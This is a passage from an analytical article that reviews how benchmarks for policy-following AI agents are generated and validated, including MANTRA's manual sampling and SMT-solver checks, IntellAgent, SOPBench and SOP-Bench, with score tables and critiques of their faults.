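| Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 → 0.56 | 0.87 → 0.55 | 0.94 → 0.61 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.72 → 0.34 | 0.88 → 0.44 | 0.90 → 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.54 | 0.81 → 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.57 → 0.49 | 0.92 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.44 |
| Qwen-32B | GPT-5.2 | 0.36 → 0.10 | 0.56 → 0.39 | 0.28 → 0.31 |

The reported fall in Gemini-3-Flash's score, from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61, mixes two measures, because the 0.28 is a pass^3 score. On single attempts with the same simulated customer, its score fell to 0.55–0.61, which is still a large drop.

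The new tasks can also separate models that the old ones couldn't. With Gemini-3-Flash as the customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3-Flash both scored 0.72 on the old airline tasks, but on the new ones Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64 and Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.34. Gemini-3-Flash also wrote the tasks and served as the verifier, though this doesn't seem to have given it an advantage.

### Whether the tasks cover more

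To measure variety, Keren and colleagues take every run of two to six consecutive tools in the reference solutions and calculate what share of the runs are distinct. For example, the sequence A, B, A, B contains the pairs AB, BA and AB, so two of its three pairs are distinct, a ratio of 0.67. Averaged over the run lengths, this ratio rose from 0.37 to 0.78 for airline tasks, from 0.39 to 0.65 for retail and from 0.38 to 0.71 for telecom. All 50 new airline sequences are different.

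The average weighted edit distance between two airline sequences also rose by 124%, from 3.76 to 8.42. This figure is less convincing because the average sequence grew from 2.84 calls to 11.36, and longer sequences have more room to differ. The distance divided by the average length fell from about 1.3 to 0.7.

Reference solutions can cover more tool calls than the benchmark actually tests. Only three of the ten calls in Cohen's task change the database, so an agent graded on the final state could skip the other seven and still pass if it somehow got those three right. In practice, agents do seem to make more varied calls, since the ratio of distinct runs in successful airline attempts rose from 0.43 to 0.80.

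### Difficulty or defects

Agents could score lower on the new tasks because the tasks are harder or because some are broken. The best evidence against broken tasks is that 263 of the 278 were each solved by at least one agent. Keren and colleagues examined the other 15 by hand, found them all valid, and attributed the failures to the agents. Few of the tasks, if any, can therefore be impossible.

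But agents don't always fail a defective task. If an instruction is ambiguous, an agent passes whenever the simulated customer's choice happens to match the reference solution, so such defects would show up in tasks that agents solved only sometimes. Yao and colleagues checked such tasks for tau-bench, but Keren and colleagues didn't.

The simulated customer may also cause some of the failures. Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.34 on the new airline tasks with one customer model and 0.56 with the other, a gap of 22 points, compared with 10 points on the old tasks. GPT-5.2 did better with the customer model that Gemini-3-Flash did worse with, so neither customer model is harder for both agents. Some of this could be chance, since there are only 50 airline tasks and Keren and colleagues give no error bars. But customer mistakes ruined 6–13% of the tau2-bench conversations that Barres and colleagues reviewed,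 and a customer who has to lie, resist and then give in at the right moment has more chances to make them. Keren and colleagues don't report how often their customers made mistakes.

Comparing the clear and harder versions of the same tasks gives some idea of why success rates fell. Success rates in airline and retail were 36–55% lower on tasks that a Gemini model had made harder, and 16–37% lower when GPT-5.2 had. Both versions have the same reference calls, so a bad tool sequence can't explain this difference, although ambiguities introduced in the rewriting could. Agents also scored about 30% lower on the half of the tasks with longer sequences, and 43% lower on the half with more changes to the database. Real difficulty would produce this pattern, but long tasks also have more places for a defect.

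An experiment with AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, separates the two steps more clearly. Keren and colleagues sampled sequences of tool calls from existing solutions, had GPT-5.4 turn them into 50 tasks, and then made those tasks harder. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed in a single run and its score on 24 original tasks.

| Agent | Original | New, before hardening | New, after hardening |
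|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5 | 86 | 56 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0 | 84 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2 | 84 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7 | 84 | 54 |

Before hardening, the new tasks were no more difficult than the originals, and for DeepSeek-3.1 they were much easier, so new combinations of tools didn't by themselves make the tasks harder. The researchers used Claude and Gemini as targets when hardening the tasks, so those two models' scores were expected to fall, but the DeepSeek models' scores fell by similar amounts. Although hardening lowered the scores, the hardened tasks barely separate the four models, whose scores lie within 10 points of each other, compared with 46 points on the small set of originals.

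Most of the fall in scores on the customer-service tasks is probably due to real difficulty, much of which comes from dealing with evasive and dishonest customers. The share due to defects in the tasks is unknown, and measuring it would require people to review a random sample of all the tasks.

### Starting from a catalogue of tools

Other generators begin with a list of tools and have a language model think of uses for them. *ToolLLM* (2023) introduced ToolBench, which draws on 16,464 real web services in 49 categories. According to the review *Exploring Autonomous Agents through the Lens of Large Language Models* (2024), ChatGPT wrote instructions involving one or more of these services and then searched for a chain of calls to carry out each one. When one chain failed, it could go back and try another. *ToolGate* (2026) reports that this produced more than 126,000 pairs of instructions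 and solutions.

The generator in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) picks a random set of tools, such as 10 out of 30, and accepts a task only if the agent completes it using exactly those tools. Choosing 10 tools from 30 gives about 30 million possible sets, but the generator doesn't choose the order of the tools.

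In a large catalogue, one service rarely produces what another needs. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 28 servers with 250 tools, where each server's tools are meant to work together. A language model looks for chains in which one tool's output supplies the next tool's input, and writes a task around them. In one task, the agent plans a week of hiking from Denver, combining data on parks, weather and driving routes. A model rates each task for solvability and usefulness, and a task must score at least 9 out of 10 for solvability. This rating is weaker evidence of solvability than TASTE's verifier provides, because it doesn't require solving the task, but people also inspected the tasks. The model then rewrites the instruction without tool names or steps, so the agent has to work out which tools to use.

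The final benchmark has 104 tasks. Programs check that the agent's calls name real tools, have valid arguments and run successfully, and an LLM judge scores the rest. The best of 20 models, GPT-5, got 0.749 overall. Almost all the stronger models made valid calls more than 98% of the time, so most of the differences came from the judge's scores. Anand and colleagues point out in their comparison of benchmarks that both ToolBench and MCP-Bench need an LLM judge for grading.

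Both also lack a rulebook that the agent must obey. The order of calls in MCP-Bench mostly follows from what the tools need. For example, a call to look up a park's campsites fails if the agent hasn't found the park yet. In the procurement example, `create_purchase_order` works even when the monitor is in stock. Only the manual forbids it, so a generator given only the tools can't find this rule.

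TASTE uses the policy manuals from tau2-bench, and its judge checks sequences against them. But it spreads its tasks over combinations of tools and doesn't try to cover every rule, which would require sampling from the manuals themselves. Suppose two customers each want to cancel a flight, one with insurance and the other within 24 hours of booking. In both cases the agent looks up the reservation and cancels it, so TASTE treats them as the same sequence and samples it only once, even though they test different rules.

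## Turning a manual into scenarios and checks

Manuals are not written as sets of test tasks. The longest one that Anand and colleagues use, the Flight Safety Foundation's guide to airline cabin safety, has 16,644 words and covers topics from carry-on bags to bomb threats. Only a few of its paragraphs apply to a request about a bag, and those may depend on a definition or a list many pages away.

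Length is only part of the difficulty. Some instructions in the instruction-following benchmark AgentIF are almost as long, at up to 15,630 words, but each covers a single task, and nearly every clause applies to it.

### From a manual to a draft task

MANTRA, Anand and colleagues' generator, uses six steps to turn a manual and a description of the agent's tools into draft tasks. Ordinary code carries out steps 1 and 3, and a language model, GPT-5.4, does the others.

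1. Split the manual into passages. MANTRA begins with the whole document as one passage. If a passage is longer than a set limit, MANTRA splits it at the next level of headings, first into chapters, then into sections and so on. The cabin-safety manual ends up as 121 passages.
2. Find the links between passages. The model reads each passage alongside a table of contents and can open other passages if it needs to. It records both direct references and implicit ones, such as a term that another passage explains. The result is a graph, a network whose links run from each passage to its subsections and to the passages it refers to.
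3. Sample a few passages, usually two to four.
4. Select the tools that are relevant to those passages.
5. Write scenarios, four for each sample. Each scenario has a request with concrete names and amounts, and a list of facts that hold at the start.
6. Draft the checks, which specify what the sampled passages require and forbid, given those facts.

The procurement rules come from an invented company's manual of 566 words and 12 passages, which also covers software and business travel. Suppose MANTRA samples the passages on stock and delivery. The stock rules involve tools for checking the inventory, assigning a picker, placing orders and consulting the legacy portal. The delivery rules add a tool for setting delivery options. They require a signature for hardware worth more than $2,000, and if that hardware is going to a residential address, it must arrive between 6 and 9 p.m.

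The model used these two passages to write a request for a Dell laptop for an employee called Priya Nand. The laptop costs $2,150 and is going to her home office, so both delivery rules apply. The request doesn't mention whether the laptop is in stock, because the agent can look that up. Facts that the agent can't look up have to be in the request, so Maya Torres's request for a monitor mentions that it is still pending and that nobody has created a purchase order.

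The generator has all the facts, including those missing from the request, so it can work out which branch of the manual applies. Nand's laptop is in stock, and the model drafted the four checks mentioned earlier, which lack a stock lookup:

- `call(assign_warehouse_picker, item_id=HW-001, quantity=1)`
- `call(set_delivery_options, is_residential=true, item_value=2150)`
- `no_call(create_purchase_order)`
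- `no_call(check_legacy_portal)`

If the laptop were out of stock with a delivery time of five days, the same two passages would require a priority order and no picker.

Because the checks contain the scenario's actual values, they can be too specific. Some drafts required one exact wording of a delivery address, so an agent that wrote "United Kingdom" instead of "UK" would have failed. Anand and colleagues removed these requirements by hand.

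### How the choice of passages shapes a task

If MANTRA had sampled only the stock rules, the request would not have needed a price or an address, and no check would have covered delivery options. Sample size is therefore the main way to control difficulty. A larger sample should produce a request that involves more rules, and sampling from distant parts of the manual should make the agent combine rules that don't appear together.

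Anand and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the passages:

- Uniform sampling picks passages at random.
- Coverage-driven sampling picks the passages that earlier samples have used least, and breaks ties at random.
- Coverage islands starts with a little-used passage and adds passages linked to it. It starts a second cluster elsewhere in the manual only if this improves coverage more than extending the first one.

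They generated scenarios from the cabin-safety manual with each method and three sample sizes. With six passages, the results were:

| Method | Topics of the sampled passages | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Bomb handling, signs of rapid decompression, steps after a decompression, passengers with disabilities, expected turbulence, final descent | Prepare for landing. A passenger with a cane insists on staying in an exit row, and her grandson is in a child seat. |
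| Coverage-driven | Stowing bags, general rules, passengers who can't walk, turbulence terms, turbulence procedures, escorts | Tell the crew and passengers about the ride conditions that the captain has just reported, and stow two misplaced bags. |
| Coverage islands | Six passages on reporting hazards | Log a confidential report that a catering cart blocked an exit door for 11 minutes. |

Anand and colleagues prefer coverage islands because the resulting requests resemble a single piece of real work. They say uniform sampling produces contrived requests that mix unrelated topics. But the uniform request in the table is fairly coherent, because it involves neither a bomb nor a decompression. The model seems to have left out the passages that didn't fit.

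The same thing happened with larger samples. A coverage-driven sample of ten passages, on topics including turbulence, medical emergencies and hazard reports, produced a request only about where to put two bags. A larger sample therefore doesn't guarantee that the task involves more rules. MANTRA may also overestimate its coverage, since it counts every sampled passage as used, even if the request doesn't involve that passage.

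Coverage islands did better with ten passages, eight about hazard reports and two about fires. In the resulting request, smoke is coming from a galley oven, and the agent must handle the emergency and then keep a crew member's report confidential, so the task does need both clusters. But Anand and colleagues print only one cabin-safety example for each combination of method and size, and they didn't measure how realistic or difficult the requests were. The choice of method made little difference for the procurement manual, which is so short that all three methods selected much the same passages.

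Details can make a request difficult even when it involves few rules. In the request about two bags, one is a 4 kg suitcase. The overhead bin already holds 18 kg of its 22 kg limit, so the suitcase only just fits. The other bag fits under the seat. The only other free places are a lavatory and a ledge at the bulkhead, and the agent has to know it can't use them.

The finished benchmark covers six manuals. Three come from tau2-bench, and another is a fan-written guide to working as a doctor in the video game *Sneaky Sasquatch*.

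| Manual | Words | Tools | Average checks per task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations, including procurement | 566 | 20 | 5.6 | 63 |
| *Sneaky Sasquatch* doctor | 1,338 | 23 | 6.2 | 47 |
| Cabin safety | 16,644 | 148 | 2.8 | 43 |
| Retail | 1,158 | 16 | 4.8 | 44 |
| Airline | 1,313 | 14 | 4.4 | 57 |
| Telecom | 3,715 | 13 | 2.8 | 31 |

The longest manual doesn't have the most demanding tasks, at least by number of checks. It has only 43 tasks for its 121 passages, and tasks from the same sample share passages, so much of the manual is probably untested. Some passages can't support a useful task. The introduction to the operations manual, for example, only explains what the document is for, and Anand and colleagues discarded trivial tasks generated from passages like this.

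### When the sample leaves out a linked passage

One passage in the *Sneaky Sasquatch* guide covers patients who don't know what is wrong with them. If the patient turns out to have diabetes, the treatment is insulin or a food high in glucose, "for example, Cookies". Another passage lists foods high in glucose, including corn, yogurt, cake and soda.

MANTRA sampled the first passage without the second. The model wrote a scenario about a patient with diabetes and drafted a check that required the agent to give the patient cookies. An agent that read the whole guide and chose cake would have failed the check despite following the instructions. Anand and colleagues changed the check by hand to accept any food high in glucose. They don't say whether the revised check also accepted insulin, which the sampled passage allows.

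MANTRA had found the link between the two passages in step 2, so the fault was in the sampling. Coverage islands tends to follow links, but it stops when the sample is full and can leave out material that a sampled passage refers to.

This kind of error is possible in any task because the agent receives the whole manual, while the model that drafts the checks works only from the sample. If a rule outside the sample changes what the agent should do, the checks will be wrong or incomplete. In one finished task, the agent has to book a four-day trip from Boston to Toronto. The sample contained only the manual's introduction and the opening of its travel section, which tells staff to book through a particular portal. It omitted the subsections on regional exceptions and on trips over budget. If either required something more for this trip, the checks would not test for it.

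MANTRA could always add the passages that a sampled passage refers to, but in a manual with many cross-references, each added passage would bring in more, and the sample would soon be large. It might be better to show the linked passages only to the model that drafts the checks, without requiring the request to involve them. Neither change would help if the language model had missed the link, and Anand and colleagues don't report how often it misses them.

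### Choosing rules that come up together

*IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) also samples from a graph, but its links represent how likely two policies are to come up in the same conversation. A language model extracts the policies from a company's instructions, rates the difficulty of each, and scores this likelihood from 1 to 10 for every pair.

To create a task, IntellAgent picks a total difficulty and a starting policy at random. It then walks through the graph, moving from one policy to the next with a probability proportional to their score, until the difficulties of the policies it has visited add up to more than the chosen total. If `E(g, h)` is the score for policies `g` and `h`, the probability of moving from `g` to `h` is

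`P(h | g) = E(g, h) / (sum of E(g, k) over all other policies k)`

If three policies have scores of 9, 6 and 1 with the current policy, IntellAgent picks the first with a probability of 56%, the second with 38% and the third with 6%.

Levi and Kadar use an airline example to show why they choose policies with a weighted walk instead of always following the highest score. They start from the policy that customers can't add insurance to a reservation after booking. Always following the highest score leads only to other policies about changing reservations. Ignoring the scores leads to policies on refund times and cabin classes, which have little to do with the starting policy. The weighted walk finds one policy about changes and one about cancellations, a combination that a real customer might need.

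The scores are a language model's guesses, though Levi and Kadar suggest using real conversations to improve them. Scoring every pair also takes a lot of computation for long manuals, since a manual with 121 policies has 7,260 pairs.

MANTRA's links, such as the one from the treatment for diabetes to the list of foods, help a generator interpret a rule correctly. IntellAgent's scores for how often two rules come up together help it write a realistic request. A generator could use both, and Anand and colleagues mention weighted sampling like IntellAgent's as future work.

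IntellAgent also creates the database for each task. It first writes the scenario with symbols in place of specific details. In one example, customer U1 wants to change their address from A1 to A2, and also asks about order O1, which belongs to their spouse, U2. The agent must verify U1's identity and refuse to discuss the spouse's order. IntellAgent then adds database records for both people and the order, and replaces the symbols with their details. This makes it less likely that a request refers to an order that doesn't exist.

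The grading is weaker because it relies on language models. A simulated customer is given a description of how the agent should behave, and ends the conversation when the agent finishes the task or breaks a policy. An LLM judge then decides whether the customer's reason for stopping was correct and lists the policies the agent broke.

To show that the tasks are sound, Levi and Kadar compared six models' success rates on IntellAgent and tau-bench, and found a correlation of 0.98 for airline tasks and 0.92 for retail. The two benchmarks therefore rank models similarly, but six models of very different ability could produce a high correlation even if many individual verdicts were wrong. GPT-4o, one of the six models tested, also wrote the tasks, played the customer and judged the results. But IntellAgent did show that all the models had trouble with policies that require the customer's consent,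 a weakness that final-state grading misses.

### Varying the facts systematically

Li and colleagues start from their hand-coded rules instead of a manual. In AgentOrca, the first version of SOPBench, a language model generates situations that satisfy different rules.

For example, an agent may schedule a driving test only if the person is old enough, is eligible to take the test and has asked for a valid time slot. These three conditions give eight combinations of true and false, and the agent may schedule the test in only one of them. The generator selects a combination, and the language model fills in a matching person and database. The code determines whether the agent should act or refuse, so the correct answer does not depend on a model's interpretation of the rule.

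Rules can combine conditions in four ways:

- One condition has to hold, such as valid insurance before renewing a vehicle's registration.
- Several conditions all have to hold, as for the driving test.
- Any one of several conditions is enough. To prove their identity, people can give either a password or a social security number.
- Several conditions have to hold, and the agent must check them in a fixed order. To renew vehicle insurance, it first checks that the person has a registered vehicle and then that the vehicle is insured.

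The four types can be nested, so one task can involve a fairly complicated rule.

MANTRA has no such system for varying the facts. Anand and colleagues print three generated requests for hardware going to a home address, with totals of $2,005, $2,040 and $2,150. All are just above the $2,000 threshold, so they test whether an agent applies the delivery rules when it should. But an agent that applied those rules to every item, regardless of price, would also handle all three correctly. SOPBench's method would add a request for a $1,900 laptop, to which the rules don't apply.

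In return, MANTRA can combine more kinds of work in one request than AgentOrca, as in the request with a galley fire and a confidential report. Every task in AgentOrca has a single main action, such as scheduling a test, plus the checks the agent must make beforehand.

### Writing the procedure and the data together

Each procedure in SOP-Bench covers one type of work, such as registering a patient, and every task for that procedure follows it from the beginning, so there is no need to find the relevant passage. The longest procedure has 4,492 tokens, or roughly 3,400 words.

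Nandi and colleagues start with an expert's draft of the procedure. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, designs a data schema, which lists every piece of information in the process and its possible values, and revises the draft to fit it. Without a schema, the procedure might include a vague instruction, such as to calculate a patient's smoking risk using the "preferred methodology". The schema limits smoking status to never, former or current, which makes the instruction precise enough to follow. The model then generates the data for each task and writes the tools, with experts checking every step.

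This produces clear tasks but removes some of the vagueness that makes real manuals difficult. Nandi and colleagues put some back by adding ambiguous instructions, irrelevant details and unnecessary tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 37% of video annotation tasks with only the 6 tools it needed, and 20.8% with another 20 added.

The two versions of the paper differ on who wrote the procedures. In the first, from 2025, Nandi and colleagues say the language model wrote them from a one-line description of the work and a summary of its steps, and people checked the results. In the 2026 version, they say experts wrote the procedures and AI refined them. The ten original procedures have the same lengths and numbers of tasks in both versions, so they appear to be the same texts. It is therefore unclear how much they reflect how companies write their instructions.

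The data include the path to each decision, so the grading could cover it, but the reported success rate depends only on whether the agent's final answer is correct.

### What people still have to build

The four generators need different kinds of human work for a new domain. The sizes below are for their current versions, including the one *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes.

| Generator | What people provide | What is automatic | Current size |
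|---|---|---|---|
| MANTRA | Manual, tools, database and a review of finished tasks | Links, samples, scenarios and checks | 285 tasks in 6 domains |
| IntellAgent | Policy text, database structure and tools | Policy graph, scenarios, database records and grading | 1,000 scenarios in each of 2 domains |
| SOPBench | Tools, database structure and every rule as text and code | Individual cases and grading | More than 900 tasks in 7 domains |
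| SOP-Bench | Draft procedure and expert checks at every step | Data, tools and revision of the procedure | 2,411 tasks in 12 domains |

SOPBench needs the most work on the rules themselves. Li and colleagues coded 92 separate conditions for the five domains of its first version. MANTRA avoids this work, but its tests need more than a manual. Anand and colleagues took the tools and databases for three of their domains from tau2-bench and had to build them for the other three, including 148 tools for cabin safety. A company that already uses an agent would have the tools but would still need a copy of its database in which the agent could safely make mistakes.

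The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to how many rules it covers. SOP-Bench has the most tasks, but they come from only 13 procedures, two of which are easy and hard versions of the same procedure. Each procedure has an average of 185 tasks, which apply it to different data.

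## Validating generated checks with a second model of the manual

A wrong check misgrades every agent that attempts the task. Coding generators catch many faults by running the reference solution, but a task drafted from a manual has none. MANTRA instead has the language model describe the sampled passages a second time, in a different form called a world model. It then uses an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical formulas or proves that none exist, to look for traces on which the checks and the world model disagree.

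Each set of checks applies to one request with particular names and amounts, but a world model covers the passages in general, so the four scenarios from a sample share the same world model.

### What a world model contains

A world model has state variables, such as whether an item is in stock, and an entry for each tool. The entry lists the tool's preconditions, which must hold before the agent may call it, and its effects on the variables. The table shows a simplified model of the procurement rules, combining two fragments from the paper by Anand and colleagues. It covers standard orders but not priority ones.

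| Tool | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `check_inventory` | none | `inventory_checked` becomes true |
| `assign_warehouse_picker` | `in_stock` and `inventory_checked` are true | `picker_assigned` becomes true |
| `check_legacy_portal` | none | `legacy_checked` becomes true |
| `create_purchase_order` | `in_stock` is false and `legacy_checked` is true | `po_created` becomes true |

For Maya Torres's monitor, `in_stock` starts as true and the other variables as false. `inventory_checked` records what the agent has done, so a precondition can express a rule about the order of calls.

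The language model writes all this in a small formal language. Ordinary code rejects entries with errors, such as a misspelled tool name, and returns them to the language model for correction. Any variable that an entry doesn't mention keeps its value, so the language model doesn't have to specify, for example, that assigning a picker leaves the stock unchanged.

Ordinary code then turns the checks and the world model into formulas for traces of at most 16 calls. It makes 17 copies of each state variable, one for the start and one for the moment after each call. Shorter traces end in empty steps that change nothing. For every step `i` from 0 to 15, the entry for the picker becomes:

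`callᵢ = assign_warehouse_picker ⇒ in_stockᵢ ∧ inventory_checkedᵢ ∧ picker_assignedᵢ₊₁`

In words, if the agent assigns a picker at step `i`, the item must be in stock and the agent must already have checked this. After the step, a picker is assigned. The generated checks become formulas about the same 16 steps.

With only four tools, there are more than four billion sequences of 16 calls, even without counting different arguments. The solver, Z3, works on the formulas and doesn't have to try each sequence. Anand and colleagues chose a limit of 16 because most tasks need only a few calls and the solver becomes much slower with longer traces. With this limit, the solver can't find a disagreement that only appears after more than 16 calls.

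### The two searches

The forward search looks for a trace that passes every check but breaks a precondition. Such a trace means the checks are too weak or the world model is too strict.

Asking the solver for any trace that passes the checks and violates the world model doesn't work well. It could return a useless answer, such as a trace in which the agent assigns a picker and `picker_assigned` stays false. Anand and colleagues therefore require every effect to hold, along with all the rules for tools that the checks don't mention. The solver may break only the preconditions of tools that appear in the checks:

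`checks ∧ effects ∧ rules for other tools ∧ ¬(preconditions of tools in the checks)`

The backward search looks for checks that are too strict. It takes each check `c` in turn and asks for a trace that the world model allows and that only `c` rejects:

`world model ∧ all checks except c ∧ ¬c`

If such a trace exists, an LLM judge decides whether to remove `c`.

### The picker and the stock check

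An early draft of Torres's task required the agent to check the stock and to assign a picker, but in no particular order. The forward search returned this trace:

1. `assign_warehouse_picker(HWM2741, 1)`
2. `check_inventory(Dell UltraSharp U2723QE)`

The trace passes the draft checks because it contains both calls. But it assigns the picker first, while `inventory_checked` is still false, which breaks a precondition. MANTRA repaired the draft by adding `precedes(check_inventory, assign_warehouse_picker)`, which this trace fails.

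Anand and colleagues say that the inconsistency then disappears, but by their own formulas it should remain. An agent that assigns a picker both before and after checking the stock still satisfies `precedes`, and its first call still breaks the precondition. Another forward search should find such a trace, unless some other check rules it out. The repair also needs an `after` check.

The backward search finds nothing wrong with the repaired checks, even if they also forbid purchase orders. The world model doesn't allow the two calls in the wrong order, or a purchase order for an item in stock. Removing either of the two required calls from the checks makes no difference, because `precedes` already requires both.

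### What the solver cannot decide

The world model describes which calls are allowed but not which are required, so an agent that does nothing complies with it. The backward search is therefore much less useful for checks that require a call.

In the task about Priya Nand's $2,150 laptop, one check requires the agent to set the delivery options. An agent could satisfy the other checks and the world model just by assigning a picker, so the backward search flags the delivery check as possibly too strict, although the manual clearly requires a signature and evening delivery. The published task still includes the check, so the LLM judge presumably kept it, with little input from the solver.

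If the language model had omitted the delivery check, neither search would have detected the omission. Leaving out the call breaks no precondition, and the backward search only examines checks that already exist. This is a serious gap for a compliance benchmark, since missing calls account for most of the checks that agents fail.

The judge may also keep a check that the world model doesn't support. In one telecom task, a customer called Maya Chen has a suspended phone line, and the agent must look up Chen's bills before restoring it. Under the world model printed with the task, the agent could restore the line first. A similar task about a customer called Priya Nair requires no bill lookup. Chen also asks why the line is down, which may justify the difference, but that is a judgement about the request that the solver didn't establish.

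In at least one printed task, the world model and the check disagree in a way that the forward search should have caught. The agent has to look up an airline customer's saved payment methods. The world model allows only one such lookup, a restriction that isn't in the sampled passage, while the task's only check allows any number. A trace with two lookups therefore passes the check but breaks a precondition. Perhaps the printed world model isn't the version that MANTRA validated, or the search was less thorough than the published formula. The mistake doesn't affect grading, which uses only the checks, but it does make the validation less reassuring.

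### Repairs and yield

A fault in a shared world model can cause conflicts in all four scenarios. MANTRA therefore first has an LLM judge examine the conflicting traces from the whole sample and decide whether they share a cause in the world model. If they do, the judge proposes a single repair. MANTRA treats any remaining conflicts as evidence of faults in the checks, which the judge repairs scenario by scenario. The judge has to choose from fixed types of edits, and ordinary code applies them, so a repair can't produce an invalid formula.

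MANTRA allows up to five rounds of this. After that, a person can examine the scenario, the conflicting trace and the relevant passages in a web interface and edit the checks or the world model. Later automatic repairs can't overwrite these edits without approval. Anand and colleagues didn't use manual review for their benchmark and instead discarded the unresolved drafts.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
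| Drafts | 703 |
| Passed the forward search | 373 |
| Passed the backward search | 297 |
| Kept after human inspection | 285 |

About 41% of the drafts became tasks. Drafts are cheap to produce, so the cost of discarding the rest matters less than which drafts are kept.

These figures are for GPT-5.4. Anand and colleagues also tried open models that people can run on their own computers. The best, Qwen3.6 with 36 billion parameters, had only 11 of 48 scenarios validated after 13 rounds in one run. Two smaller models struggled to write valid world models and checks, even with repeated corrections. A company that can't send its manual to an outside provider would therefore get far fewer tasks, at least with models of that size.

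### Faults that people found

Anand and colleagues inspected every task that passed both searches. They removed 12 and edited the checks of some others. Besides the overly specific delivery addresses and the patient who had to be given cookies, they found:

- Airline checks that required city names such as "New York", although the booking tool expects airport codes such as JFK.
- Checks that allowed a medical test only once, although the manual sets no such limit.
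- Checks that required an exact wording for the reason for cancelling a flight.

The solver can't find these faults if the world model has no rule that conflicts with them. For example, it can't distinguish a city name from an airport code, because it treats both as text.

For future versions, Anand and colleagues suggest having the solver find a trace that satisfies both the checks and the world model, and then running that trace with the actual tools. This would be equivalent to running a coding task's reference solution. It should catch the city names, because the booking would fail. It would also catch contradictory checks, which pass the forward search automatically because no trace can satisfy them.

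Human inspection missed some faults too. In the task about a trip from Boston to Toronto, two checks forbid booking the same trip twice, but they count only bookings whose stated reason is exactly "NorthBridge compliance workshop". An agent that booked the trip twice and gave the reason as "workshop" would pass.

Another published task concerns a patient with possible hypothermia. Two of its checks forbid the agent to examine or treat a patient whose ID is blank. The manual passages don't mention blank IDs, but the world model requires a nonblank ID. The repair loop probably added these checks to resolve a conflict. They are harmless, but they show how a repair can make the checks and the world model agree by copying an invented rule from one to the other.

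### When both descriptions contain the same error

The checks and the world model can agree with each other and still both misrepresent the manual. Anand and colleagues accept this and say that MANTRA doesn't certify compliance with the original document. Their case depends on the language model making different, independent mistakes in the two descriptions, so that comparing them reveals most of the mistakes.

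Software engineers once had the same hope for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the majority's answer counts. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* by running 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, notes that many of them failed in exactly the same way on the same input.

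Suppose the checks and the world model each misrepresent 5% of a manual's rules. If their errors were independent, both would misrepresent the same 0.25% of the rules. But suppose all the errors were in the hardest tenth of the rules, and the checks and the world model each independently got half of those wrong. Their individual error rates would still be 5%, but both would now misrepresent the same 2.5% of the rules, ten times as many. The solver can still find an error in a rule that both misrepresent if they misrepresent it in different ways.

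MANTRA's two descriptions have more in common than the 27 programs did, because one language model wrote both from the same passages. The same model also judged and repaired them, so they didn't stay separate. But one lists conditions for a whole trace and the other lists rules for each tool, and this difference may lead the model to make different mistakes. A second version can still catch many errors, even if it misses more than it would if the versions failed independently. The 1986 result doesn't contradict this, since Knight and Leveson stress in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether versions fail independently.

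Anand and colleagues answer the worry about shared errors by reporting that they inspected every automatically validated task and found none in which the language model had made up the same thing in both descriptions. If they would have noticed every case, finding none in 297 tasks means the true rate is probably below about 1%. But they don't say how many people inspected each task or how often inspectors would miss an error. The blank IDs and the double booking suggest that they missed some.

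Anand and colleagues also looked for things the model had invented, but an omission shared by the checks and the world model is harder to notice. Neither requires a stock lookup for Nand's laptop. The same stock rule applies to Torres's monitor, yet there they call the requirement "missing" when the draft leaves it out. One could defend requiring the lookup in both tasks or in neither, but requiring it in only one is hard to defend.

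Nand's world model includes the variable `inventory_checked`, but no tool sets it or depends on it. A simple search for unused variables would have found this. The cookie error had a similar cause, since both descriptions came from a sample that lacked the list of other foods, so the second description couldn't supply it.

### Other attempts to turn policies into logic

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a service Amazon sells that uses a solver to check whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's policy. A language model first translates the policy into logical rules. Several models then translate each answer separately, and the solver tests whether their translations mean the same thing.

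A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, measures how reliable this agreement is. The service judged 563 answers three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

| Method | Wrong answers approved | Share of right answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| One translation | 27 | 28.0% |
| Three translations that must agree | 10 | 14.9% |
| Three LLM judges that must agree, without logic | 30 | 32.4% |

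Of the 1,689 decisions, 558 concerned answers that should not have been approved. Requiring three translations to agree reduced the wrong approvals from 27 to 10. If the mistakes had been independent, three translations would almost never have made the same one. Not all of the 10 are translation errors, because all three translations used the same formal version of the policy, which nobody had reviewed, but that version is also a shared source of error, like MANTRA's samples. Requiring agreement also nearly halved the share of right answers that the service approved.

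An and colleagues then had people spend several hours revising the formal version of an airline's refund policy. On 62 test cases, the number of wrong answers approved fell from two to none, and the share of right answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. About two thirds of these cases were available during the revision, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

The refund policy begins by denying refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Exceptions, such as for passengers who were denied boarding, appear much later. The language model translated the opening rule without its exceptions, and the solver exposed the contradiction when someone asked about denied boarding. The solver could do this because the formal version covered the whole policy. MANTRA's world model covers only a few passages, so the same error would produce no contradiction if the exceptions were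 outside those passages.

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, worked with tau2-bench's airline policy, which MANTRA also uses. They made four attempts to translate it into formulas:

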